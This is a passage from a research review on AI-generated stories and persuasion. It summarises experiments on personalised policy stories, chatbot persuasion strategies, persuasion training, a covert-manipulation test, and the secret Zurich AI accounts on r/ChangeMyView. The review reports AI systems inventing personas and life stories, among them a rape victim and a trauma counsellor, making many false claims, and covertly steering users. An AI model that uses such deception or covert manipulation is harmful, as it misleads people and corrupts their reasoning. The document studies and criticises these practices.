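Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a ready-made text on the same subject, either a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy or a NATO workshop's account of a satellite attack. The other used the same writing system to write an unrelated story, such as one about meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher people scored after writing about the policy risk.

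| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the risk, against the ready-made text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the risk, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Transportation, against the ready-made text | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.38 |
| Policy attitudes, against the ready-made text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

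"Closeness", meaning how relevant a risk feels to one's own life, rose in all four comparisons. This is unsurprising, because people had just spent six minutes imagining how cuts to science funding might affect them, and one question asked whether they could clearly imagine this.

The effect on attitudes to satellite security was larger. Participants who wrote about the attack rated the issue's personal importance at 83 out of 100 on average, compared with 72 for those who read the NATO scenario. For science funding, writing a story made little difference overall. Among people who said they knew little about the subject, it raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the ready-made story, but it had no effect on everyone else. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people change their minds more easily when they have no settled opinion. Science funding had received about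 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. But the second experiment also used different attitude questions and an updated system, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

Here too, the group that felt more was not persuaded more. Readers of the cancer story reported being more affected emotionally than people who wrote about their own delayed appointment (4.57 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale), but they supported science funding slightly less. Their support was also no higher than that of people who had been writing about celebrities or sounds that turn into colours.

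In a statistical analysis of both experiments, transportation on its own also explained almost none of the effect on attitudes. Closeness accounted for most of the effect that the analysis could explain. Oschatz and Marker's pooled data showed a similar pattern. But the researchers measured closeness, transportation and attitudes within the same few minutes, so they can't tell which came first.

The experiments didn't isolate personalisation, because no group used the system to write about a stranger's delayed appointment. The observed effect could come from the personal details, from writing a story instead of reading one, or from the choice of scenario. Personal details can also go wrong, as when the system suggested a phone call to a participant's aunt, who had died.

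Disliking AI gave participants little protection. Those with an unfavourable opinion of AI came to see the risks as closer to their own lives, as others did, and the effect on participants' attitudes didn't reliably depend on their opinion of AI.

The evidence on whether the system manipulated anyone is mixed. The researchers told participants about the general scenario in advance, and some of what people learned was a good reason to change their minds. About a third of the positive comments on the satellite exercise described discovering a dependence on satellites, often for card payments. But each story also presented its central claim as a given. The researchers' instructions specified the 14-month wait and had a hospital scheduler explain that the lost grant had caused it. Participants could reject suggested phrases, but the opening already included the wait and its cause.

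Some participants in the satellite experiment raised sensible objections. Of the substantive criticisms, 37% were that the story was implausible, and 17% were that it didn't explain how an attack caused the trouble or how policy could prevent it. Learning that card payments depend on satellites gives someone a reason to value satellites, but not yet a reason to think a particular budget would protect them. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the system could make "real or manufactured risks" feel personal. A company or political campaign could use the same software with an invented waiting time.

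### Experience and opinion in stories about schools

People may respect someone who shares a personal experience without supporting that person's cause. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, using a real dispute. An American school district with about 50,000 students was planning to redraw its school zones, and residents had sent in thousands of comments. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet combine experiences from several residents into short stories, each with a single first-person narrator.

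Unusually for invented personas, these narrators combine the experiences of several real people. After learning how the stories were made, one resident said "we've just created an avatar parent". The stories linked to the original comments, but visitors opened the links in only about 12% of active sessions on the website. Reviewers who examined 20 of the model's stories judged the citations correct only about 55% of the time.

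In a preregistered experiment, the researchers recruited parents from elsewhere in the United States and analysed responses from 198 of them. Each parent read four accounts of rezoning, two in favour and two against. Depending on the parent's group, the accounts were stories consisting mostly of experiences, stories consisting mostly of opinions, a mixture of the two, or lightly edited excerpts from the residents' comments.

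On a five-point scale, parents who read about experiences averaged 3.72 for respect towards the people behind the stories, compared with 3.29 for parents who read opinions. For trust, the averages were 3.64 and 3.26. Parents who read mixed stories also reported more respect than those who read opinions, but not significantly more trust. Parents' positions on rezoning in their own districts changed by similar amounts in all four groups.

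That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Every parent read equal numbers of stories for and against rezoning, so someone moved by both sides could have ended up where they started. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. Testing whether the extra trust makes readers easier to persuade would require a one-sided set of stories. A dishonest writer would presumably use such a set, and might leave out the opposing parents just as Vera's story leaves out Leo.

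Afterwards, the researchers asked parents whether they thought AI had written what they read, and only then told them the truth. AI was suspected by 39% of those who read experience-led stories, 48% of those who read mixed stories and 28% of those who read real excerpts. Many didn't mind when they found out, because the stories still seemed realistic. Others were upset, particularly those who had read about experiences, and some felt scammed. Overney and colleagues didn't ask parents to rate their trust again, so we don't know how much of it remained.

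Residents of the district were more accepting in interviews. They knew why the district had used AI, and several were reassured that people had checked the stories. They were also talking to a researcher over video, which may have made them more polite than the parents who typed anonymous comments.

### Persuasive wording without a story

A writer can also use more forceful language, although that doesn't always work. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) uses "narrative" to mean explanatory prose, with no plot or characters. Its 320 participants looked at facts about a person and decided, for example, whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive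 style.

Only the neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase in how often participants followed the prediction, compared with showing the prediction alone. The researchers had expected the increase to grow as the explanations became more persuasive. The extreme versions may have sounded like a sales pitch. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they had many chances to notice a confident explanation of a wrong answer.

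Marusich and colleagues found that the explanations influenced people's decisions, most clearly when the prose was calmest, but none made those decisions more accurate. An unplanned analysis suggested that this was because people who saw explanations also followed the AI more when it was wrong, and much of the extra reliance came from those cases.

AI can also make a person's own opinion more persuasive. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had British adults write paragraphs on political questions, then gave them AI versions to edit. In a later test with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' positions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and was not significant where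 that impression had changed little.

"Distortion" here averages 20 impressions, including how clear, friendly and confident a writer seems, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean AI changed the writer's opinion. The researchers also selected paragraphs with high and low distortion instead of creating them at random. AI changed readers' impressions most when the original writing was weak, so readers may have been responding to the difference between a poor paragraph and a competent one.

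### From a sentence to a whole story

The experiments measured such different things that their results can't be ranked on one scale. The table shows what each one varied and whether it used stories.

| What varied | A whole story? | Effect on judgement or impressions | Effect on belief or attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a faulty argument | No, only a sentence or a few words | Readers were worse at spotting and naming fallacies | Arguments seemed 0.04 standard deviations more convincing |
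| Writing about one's own life under a policy risk | Yes | The risk felt closer | Attitudes were 0.16 or 0.54 standard deviations higher than after a ready-made text |
| Experience or opinion in residents' accounts | Yes, but short | Experience earned more respect and trust | No detectable difference |
| Style of an explanation | No | Neutral explanations increased reliance, but accuracy didn't change | Not measured |
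| AI help with an opinion paragraph | No | Readers trusted the writer more | Readers moved 1.41 points further out of 100 |

The cleanest comparison, between an argument and the same argument with added emotion, provides the least evidence about stories. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask what readers believed beforehand, so their convincingness ratings can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The largest effect on attitudes came from a whole story, but in that experiment the participants were writing, the events were personal, and the comparison groups did something quite different. None of the five experiments measured whether an effect lasted beyond the session.

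If a company used a bedtime story to sell sleep syrup, a few emotional words might make parents slightly less likely to notice that one girl's good night doesn't prove the syrup works. A story about the parent's own child would be more worrying. A chatbot could ask for the child's name and what the family had already tried, then let the parent help write the ending. Most parents have probably given sleep syrup little thought.

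## Experiments with persuasive chatbots: storytelling compared with facts

Researchers have compared storytelling with factual argument in live chatbot conversations, mostly about politics. Factual argument persuaded people more, but storytelling also shifted their views a good deal, and many of the factual claims were false. A syrup company's chatbot could use either approach when a parent asks whether sleep syrup is safe for a six-year-old, replying with a touching story about an exhausted family or a list of reassuring studies.

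### Eight ways to argue about politics

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest comparison, from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated one of 707 political proposals, for example that the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result, and explained their opinion in writing. Most then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid. Afterwards, they rated the proposal again from 0 to 100. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

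For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt was to rely on facts and evidence. The storytelling prompt was to tell emotional stories about sympathetic people, weave in some facts, and ask for the participant's own experiences in return. Other prompts were to debate like a professional advocate, point out how many people agree (norms), appeal to the participant's moral values (moral reframing), or listen at length before arguing (deep canvassing). The last prompt described all the specialised strategies and let the model mix them.

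The table gives each strategy's advantage over the basic prompt in percentage points. The third experiment, which used only commercial models from OpenAI and xAI, has its own columns because the number of factual claims varied most there.

| Strategy | Advantage, all experiments | Advantage, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
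| Mixture | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Storytelling made no detectable difference on average. The estimated effect had a standard error of 0.23 points, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.47 to +0.43, so the experiments were large enough to rule out an average gain of more than about half a point.

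Stories did persuade people in this experiment. The basic prompt, which already told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.34 points further than the control group on a 100-point scale, and storytelling moved them about as far. The information prompt moved them 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt and a little over two points more than storytelling. This fits fairly well with Oschatz and Marker's pooled data, which also showed that stories and plain messages were close in persuasiveness.

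The think tank AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* concludes from this and related research that calm, evidence-led dialogue works best, contrary to decades of campaigning built on fear, anger and hope. This is a fair summary of the ranking, but it doesn't give campaigns a reason to drop stories altogether. The second-ranked approach was a mixture that included storytelling, and the ranking doesn't show whether the stories made it more persuasive, less persuasive, or had no effect.

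The average also combines differing results. Storytelling gained 0.75 points in one set of conversations with GPT-4o and lost 0.80 in the third experiment. Neither result is statistically significant by itself, but the four estimates differ somewhat more than they usually would by chance. Storytelling may work better with some models than with others.

It seems unlikely that the result was weak because the models ignored the instruction to tell stories. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for all the strategies, and conversations under each prompt scored highest for the strategy named in that prompt. However, no human checked those grades, and they measure whether a model told stories, not how well it told them.

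### Counting the claims

The researchers explain the ranking by arguing that information persuades people, so a strategy works to the extent that it supplies information. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in the conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts agreed closely with the model's (a correlation of 0.87).

Across the eight prompts, those that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with each extra claim corresponding to about 0.30 points of attitude change. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the interval around it runs from 0.09 to 0.99. In a separate analysis of every combination of model, training and prompt, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, or 75% among models that companies had trained themselves. Participants were also more likely to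 say they had learned a lot after the more persuasive conversations.

Storytelling fits this pattern surprisingly well. In each set of conversations, its average falls within about half a point of the best-fit straight line through the eight strategies' averages. The stories did roughly as well as the few facts in them would predict, with no obvious bonus or penalty for being stories.

In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Many of those claims were presumably about what other people think, which is a weaker reason to support a policy than evidence about what the policy would do. So the kind of claim probably matters as well as the number.

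Counting claims also cannot prove that they made the models more persuasive, because the researchers randomised the instructions, and the number of claims changed with them. The information prompt also told models to explain things clearly and address misconceptions, and either instruction could have made them more persuasive. Isolating the effect of the claims would require holding the style constant and varying only the number of facts.

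### When the facts are wrong

The most persuasive conversations were also among the least accurate. This makes the results less reassuring than they might sound, even if facts work better than stories and so give a persuader an incentive to be rational.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The information prompt lowered that share, most of all in the most talkative models:

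| Model in the third experiment | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| Grok-3 | 45% | 73% |

Under the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation. If 38% of those were inaccurate, a participant saw ten or eleven false claims in a few minutes. With the other prompts, the same model made about nine claims, roughly two of them false.

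In the library example, a chatbot that opposed the move could tell Vera's story, which is slanted but true. Or it could mention, one after another, the missing bus, a decline in visits after another town's library moved, a survey of older residents, and a figure for lost trade on the square, and the last three might be invented. Someone hearing these claims has no time to check them. Judged by its effect on a person's reasoning, the second approach may well be more manipulative, even though it involves no story.

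It isn't clear that false claims made the chatbots more persuasive. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model that it was free to make things up. Its conversations were 0.73 points less persuasive than those under the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that errors are a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. But permission to make things up lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so that condition was a weak test of whether false claims persuade.

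*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports a more worrying result from an experiment by Timm and colleagues. Chatbots told to invent plausible statistics changed people's positions significantly more often than standard human arguments did. But the chatbots also tailored their arguments to each person, so the invented statistics may not explain the difference.

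The accuracy figures probably overstate how truthful the model was under the storytelling prompt. The prompt told the model to base its story on someone it had recently talked to online. That person presumably didn't exist, or at least the model had no memory of them, so the model invented an anecdote that the participant took as a real person's experience. A fact-checker can look up the cost of a wind farm but not whether a woman called Margaret struggled to heat her flat, so the count of true and false claims probably left out invented details of this kind.

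### Tailoring, and what remained after a month

Giving the model information about the participant made it only slightly more persuasive. In the first experiment, the model received the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and in later ones it could also receive details such as age, education and party. Across all methods, this personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added as much as one point.

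Other studies of personalisation have produced conflicting results. Noels and colleagues report that people judged political advertisements more persuasive when the wording matched their personality, and that GPT-4 beat human opponents in live debates once it had some personal information about them. In another study, GPT-4's targeted political messages were not necessarily better than good general ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that some of the conflict arises because researchers mean different things by personalisation. Knowing that somebody is 54 and votes Labour may help a model choose an argument, but that is quite different from putting the person's daily routine into the plot, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did. The small effect in political chats is therefore weak evidence about stories in which the reader is the main character.

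Conversation itself mattered more. A 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. With GPT-4.5, the gap was 3.6 points. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which deep conversations and customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg's team reasonably gives more weight to its own result, because its study had far more participants than earlier studies that found no difference.

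The advantage didn't last, however. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later:

| Format (GPT-4o) | Effect immediately | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first set of issues | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Conversation, wider set of issues | 8.99 | 3.75 |
| 200-word message | 6.05 | 3.00 |

Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained, which is a lot for nine minutes of talk. But on the first set of issues, where the two formats can be compared, people who had read the short message by then differed from the control group almost as much as people who had talked, so the conversation had lost most of its advantage over the message.

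This is also a reason for caution about the ranking of strategies. All the figures in the first table come from questions that participants answered right after the conversation, and the one-month results combine the strategies. In Appel and Richter's experiment, false claims in a story had at least as much effect after two weeks as on the day participants read it. Storytelling could have caught up within the month if its effects fade more slowly than those of lists of facts, but it could also have fallen further behind.

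### How far a political chat resembles a story

For the models and issues tested, the experiments are good evidence against one version of the fear about storytelling, which is that emotional stories from a chatbot have a power over people's politics that arguments lack.

But the setting removed most of the conditions that are supposed to make stories persuasive. Moyer-Gusé's account, for example, depends on the audience not noticing the attempt to persuade it. Participants in these experiments had just rated a policy and defended their opinion in writing, then had a conversation about the same policy, which gave them clear cues to counterargue. The parent with the bedtime story has no such cues, because nothing has suggested that syrup is up for debate.

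The stories also differed from those in the older experiments. Green and Brock's students read "Murder at the Mall" from beginning to end, whereas here a model offered a short anecdote and then asked the participant to reply. It's hard to get lost in a story while typing replies. The researchers asked participants how much they enjoyed the conversation and learned from it, how strong the arguments were and whether they felt understood, but didn't measure transportation or identification. So we can't tell whether the stories absorbed people without becoming more persuasive, or never absorbed them.

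The choice of outcome may also have favoured facts. Evidence is plainly relevant to whether to support a policy, and people expect to hear some. Hackenburg's team also measured attitudes rather than intentions, and in one of the meta-analyses of health messages, stories affected intentions more than statistics did.

The participants were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot. Noels and colleagues cite another team's estimate that chatbots are about as persuasive per person as video advertisements, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to one limits their use. This is much less of a problem for stories, because people ask for them.

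A story could have a larger total effect than a fact-filled conversation, even if it persuades each person less, because more people finish it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the conversation moves people 10 points but only one person in twenty stays for it, while the story moves people 2 points and half of them finish it. Averaged over everyone who had the chance, the conversation achieves 0.5 points and the story achieves 1. Packing the story with facts would probably reduce this advantage, because more readers would stop early.

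### Training a model to persuade

The instruction is only one way to make a model more persuasive. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of extra training on open models, which anyone can modify. In supervised fine-tuning, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In reward modelling, a second model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the participant saw only the one it rated highest.

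Imitation added 0.26 points, which could be chance. Selecting replies added 2.32 points, about as much as the information prompt. It also brought a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop up to the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less from selection, 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the reverse. Their 835 American participants read short texts on ten questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation and whether arts education matters as much as science. One group read neutral texts, another read texts by GPT-4, and the other three read texts by a small Llama model at successive stages of training. The researchers first trained the Llama model on web pages about conspiracy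 theories, then added supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments, and finally added preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments in which one persuaded people more than the other.

Texts from the second stage, in which the model learned by imitation, changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the first. The third stage, in which it learned from comparisons, added only 0.03.

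The two teams' results may conflict less than they seem to. Dalmiere and colleagues measured the benefit of imitation against a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites. This is a weak baseline, and part of the gain could be a return to normal arguing. With about 170 people in each group, they could also have missed a benefit of 0.1 or even 0.2 standard deviations from the third stage. The teams' second methods also differ, since one changes the model and the other only filters what it writes.

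Strangely, GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral ones did (a difference of −0.01), whereas texts of similar length by GPT-4o moved people six points in the British experiments. The American participants rated ten issues instead of one, which may have diluted any effect. The effects of training also depended on people's initial opinions. The unexplained gap is a reason for some caution about the differences between the training stages.

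Neither team trained a model to write persuasive fiction, but the same method of selecting among drafts could be used on stories. A story app could have a model write a dozen endings and keep the one that a second model predicts will sell the most syrup, without anyone having decided to manipulate readers. Whether this would work as well for stories depends on whether the second model could learn which stories persuade people, which neither team tested.

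### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Hackenburg's team measured persuasion but did not determine how much of it was manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation itself. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, participants gave their opinion on a question about public policy, finance or health, using a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had the covert goal of steering them towards one side. The control group turned over information cards instead.

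Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again, then decided whether to commit in principle to an action and made a second decision involving money. The study is unusual because most research on AI persuasion measures only people's stated opinions.

The researchers counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's replies. The model used such cues in 30.3% of its responses when told to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal and a ban on deception. For the syrup company, this means that the wording of the hidden instruction matters a great deal, but that even an instruction that forbids deception wouldn't entirely prevent manipulation.

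The conversations changed both beliefs and behaviour. The size of the effect varied across policy, finance and health, and across the three countries. The researchers warn against assuming that a result from one place or subject holds in another, and that warning also applies to the British political experiments.

Some of the effect may have come from the format rather than from manipulation. The control group turned over cards instead of talking to the model, and Hackenburg's results suggest that conversation by itself persuades people more than a fixed text. Comparing the two groups that talked to the model would avoid this problem, because they differed only in the model's instructions.

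The most useful finding is that using more manipulative cues didn't consistently go with changing more minds, much as with Chen and colleagues' loaded words. Perhaps the cues put some people off, as Marusich and colleagues' most forceful explanations may have done. Or the model may have pressed harder on people who weren't changing their minds, so that the heaviest manipulation happened in the least successful conversations. In either case, developers can count cues to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, but the count is a poor guide to how many of them end up with the wrong medicine.

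The count has a larger gap for stories, because none of the eight cues covers getting a reader to identify with a character or leaving out what the reader most needs to know. The design would also have hidden the effect of omission, because the information was one-sided in every condition, including on the cards. If selective detail influenced the control group as much as everyone else, the comparison would not show its effect. A model that told participants about Vera and never mentioned Leo could therefore show almost no sign of manipulation in this test.

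## Evidence from Reddit: invented personal stories and changed minds

People on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, argue for their own reasons, whereas participants in a laboratory experiment know they are being studied. The forum's users also leave a public record when somebody changes their mind, and researchers have searched it for signs that stories persuade. One team posted AI-written comments on the forum without telling anyone.

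### What a delta records

A user posts an opinion, for example that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of that opinion. Posters who change their view reply to the comment that persuaded them with a delta (Δ) and explain how and why it did, according to *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016). An automated account confirms each delta and ranks users by how many they have earned.

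The person whose opinion was challenged awards the delta, which makes it better evidence than approval from onlookers. But *Change My View?* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no mark from one person almost certainly misses smaller shifts. The delta also doesn't measure how far the poster moved or whether the change lasted. A poster may award the same delta after abandoning an opinion or after only conceding an exception to it.

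### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran secret AI accounts on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025. They never published a full paper, so the results come from an unsigned extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

Their system selected posts that a model could answer without information about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on comments that had won deltas.

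The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and an LLM judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the system picked up the post.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers then discarded every post that was no longer on the forum, leaving 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% interval |
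|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Personalisation made no detectable difference, though with roughly 160 posts per condition the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. Oddly, the model trained on winning comments did about half as well as the others. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that the general result, with AI near the top of the human range, fits laboratory findings (*‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’*, 2025).

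Losing more than half the posts is a serious weakness. If posters who did not intend to change their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Assuming the three groups were equal in size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the discarded posts had produced none, the rate would be roughly 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

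### People who never existed

Many of the accounts posted invented personal stories. One posed as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15, and others as a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account, which presented itself as a domestic violence shelter worker who had "seen firsthand" the harm done by setting men against women.

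Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes an AI-generated comment about immigration whose narrator claims to be a centrist with a Hispanic wife. The narrator says that her parents came from El Salvador and her father got an amnesty in 1993, that nobody in her family has ever voted Republican, and that all but two aunts favour strict immigration control. Willison complains that the model made up half a dozen people to win an argument.

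The researchers had planned for this. In a document of prompts that Raphael Wimmer found, they forbade deception and "lying about facts and real events" but told the model that it was "allowed to make up a persona" and describe past experiences. These instructions are consistent only if a life history doesn't count as a fact, which it plainly does to a reader on the forum. An invented Salvadoran American family provides no evidence about how immigrants think, whereas a real one with those opinions would provide a little.

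An invented persona also discourages checking. A reader can ask for the source of a statistic, but questioning a stranger's account of being raped would be cruel if the account were true. This reluctance to question protects false stories as long as most such stories are true. False stories also reduce the goodwill that real survivors need.

Meta's chatbots had earlier claimed in Facebook groups to have a child in a New York school programme, but a label identified them as Meta AI. The label gave other parents a reason to disregard the advice, whereas readers on r/ChangeMyView had no such warning.

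### The ethical dispute

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. In CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They objected to experimenting on people without consent and to searching users' histories for personal details. They also reported that the university's ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", and that the researchers then switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

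The researchers also falsely told the profiling model in its prompt that the users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They wanted to know how people respond to bad actors who don't identify themselves, and thought the question important enough to justify breaking the rules. They added that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their own views, that a researcher had reviewed every comment, and that none advocated a harmful position.

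The argument about realism has some force, because people who know they are reading an AI's invented memories may well react differently. But it supports studying deception somewhere, not necessarily on this forum. Alpert and Adams (2025) note in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* that OpenAI had tested its models with a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView and recruited evaluators. The posters had also invited arguments, not false testimony. A researcher who approves a comment because its position is harmless misses the objection too, since the deception harms the reader's reasoning whatever the position.

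Sara Gilbert, who directs a research group on online communities at Cornell, thought the study had damaged the forum itself. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asks whether people will still trust that they are talking to humans, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study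 raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers then apologised and agreed not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews. One researcher reported receiving dozens of death threats.

According to the extended abstract, no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, apparently before the moderators' announcement, which listed the 13 still active.

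The debriefing also didn't ask the people who had awarded deltas whether they wanted to take them back, which would have been the most direct test of manipulation. Some might have kept them, since a good argument about teachers' pay is still good if a machine wrote it. People persuaded by the trauma counsellor's experience would have had less reason to keep theirs, because that experience was invented.

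### How much did the stories contribute?

None of the three conditions removed the personas. The conditions differed in how the models were trained and what information they had about the poster, so comparing them can't show what an invented life history added.

The human baseline is not a fair comparison. People chose which posts to answer, whereas the system assigned posts to the AI, and the baseline includes every direct reply, even hasty ones. Each AI comment was selected from 16 drafts, while most people presumably post their first. The AI comments were also long, with a median of 226 words, compared with 59 in an older collection of comments from the forum, where longer comments earned more deltas. The researchers' statistical checks covered reply speed, topic and readability, but these would not correct for the number of drafts.

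Willison adds that the experiment may have compared liars with honest people instead of AI with humans. A person free to invent a relative with the right experience for every debate might also persuade more often. This is a good objection to the comparison between AI and humans, but it assumes that the inventions helped, which the experiment can't establish.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a Llama model to label 1,532 of the comments after Reddit released them. The model labelled 42.9% as claiming an identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity; 64.7% as appealing to personal experience; and 74.8% as referring to outside sources, such as laws or research. At least 39% of the comments must therefore have combined personal experience with outside sources. A comment that told a story and won a delta may have won it because of a study it cited.

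Other research on the forum suggests that most human comments claim no authority from either experience or sources, so the AI accounts made both kinds of claim more often. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 43.8% of the comments used a vivid case as evidence of how common something is, and 20.4% generalised from very few cases. Both errors can make a story mislead readers about the wider world. A model assigned these labels, so their accuracy depends on that model, but two human raters agreed with about 95% of its labels for these reasoning errors.

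The analysis didn't test whether comments with personas earned more deltas. The released data also didn't include the condition each comment came from.

### Stories in a million human comments

In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories are associated with deltas in human-written comments. The comments date from 2013 to 2015, long before chatbots could have written them.

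Seven students judged whether 620 posts and comments were stories. A text's narrativity is the share of students who called it a story, from 0 to 1. Smaller groups of the same students also rated features such as suspense from 1 to 5. The researchers trained language models on 496 of the texts to predict these judgements and kept 124 for testing.

The story classifier matched the majority's verdict on 88% of the test texts, with an F1 score of 0.84. That is good for a judgement on which people differ, as the students' agreement with one another was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had deliberately chosen discussions rich in stories, so the test is less informative about the forum's ordinary comments. The F1 score fell to 0.78 on texts from a different collection.

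Nabhani and colleagues then applied the classifier to 963,253 comments. The odds of a delta were 57% higher for each standard-deviation increase in narrativity. About 1.1% of comments earned a delta, so such an increase would raise a typical comment's chance to about 1.8%.

The analysis controlled for length and gave each commenter and each original poster their own baseline, in case skilled debaters tell more stories or some posters award deltas more readily. The table shows odds ratios for individual features, first for an increase of one standard deviation and then for presence versus absence.

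| Feature | More of it | Present or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about missing details of past events | 1.82 | 2.05 |
| Suspense about what will happen | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Events in a clear order | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Characters who drive the action | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Surprise | 0.89 | 1.51 |

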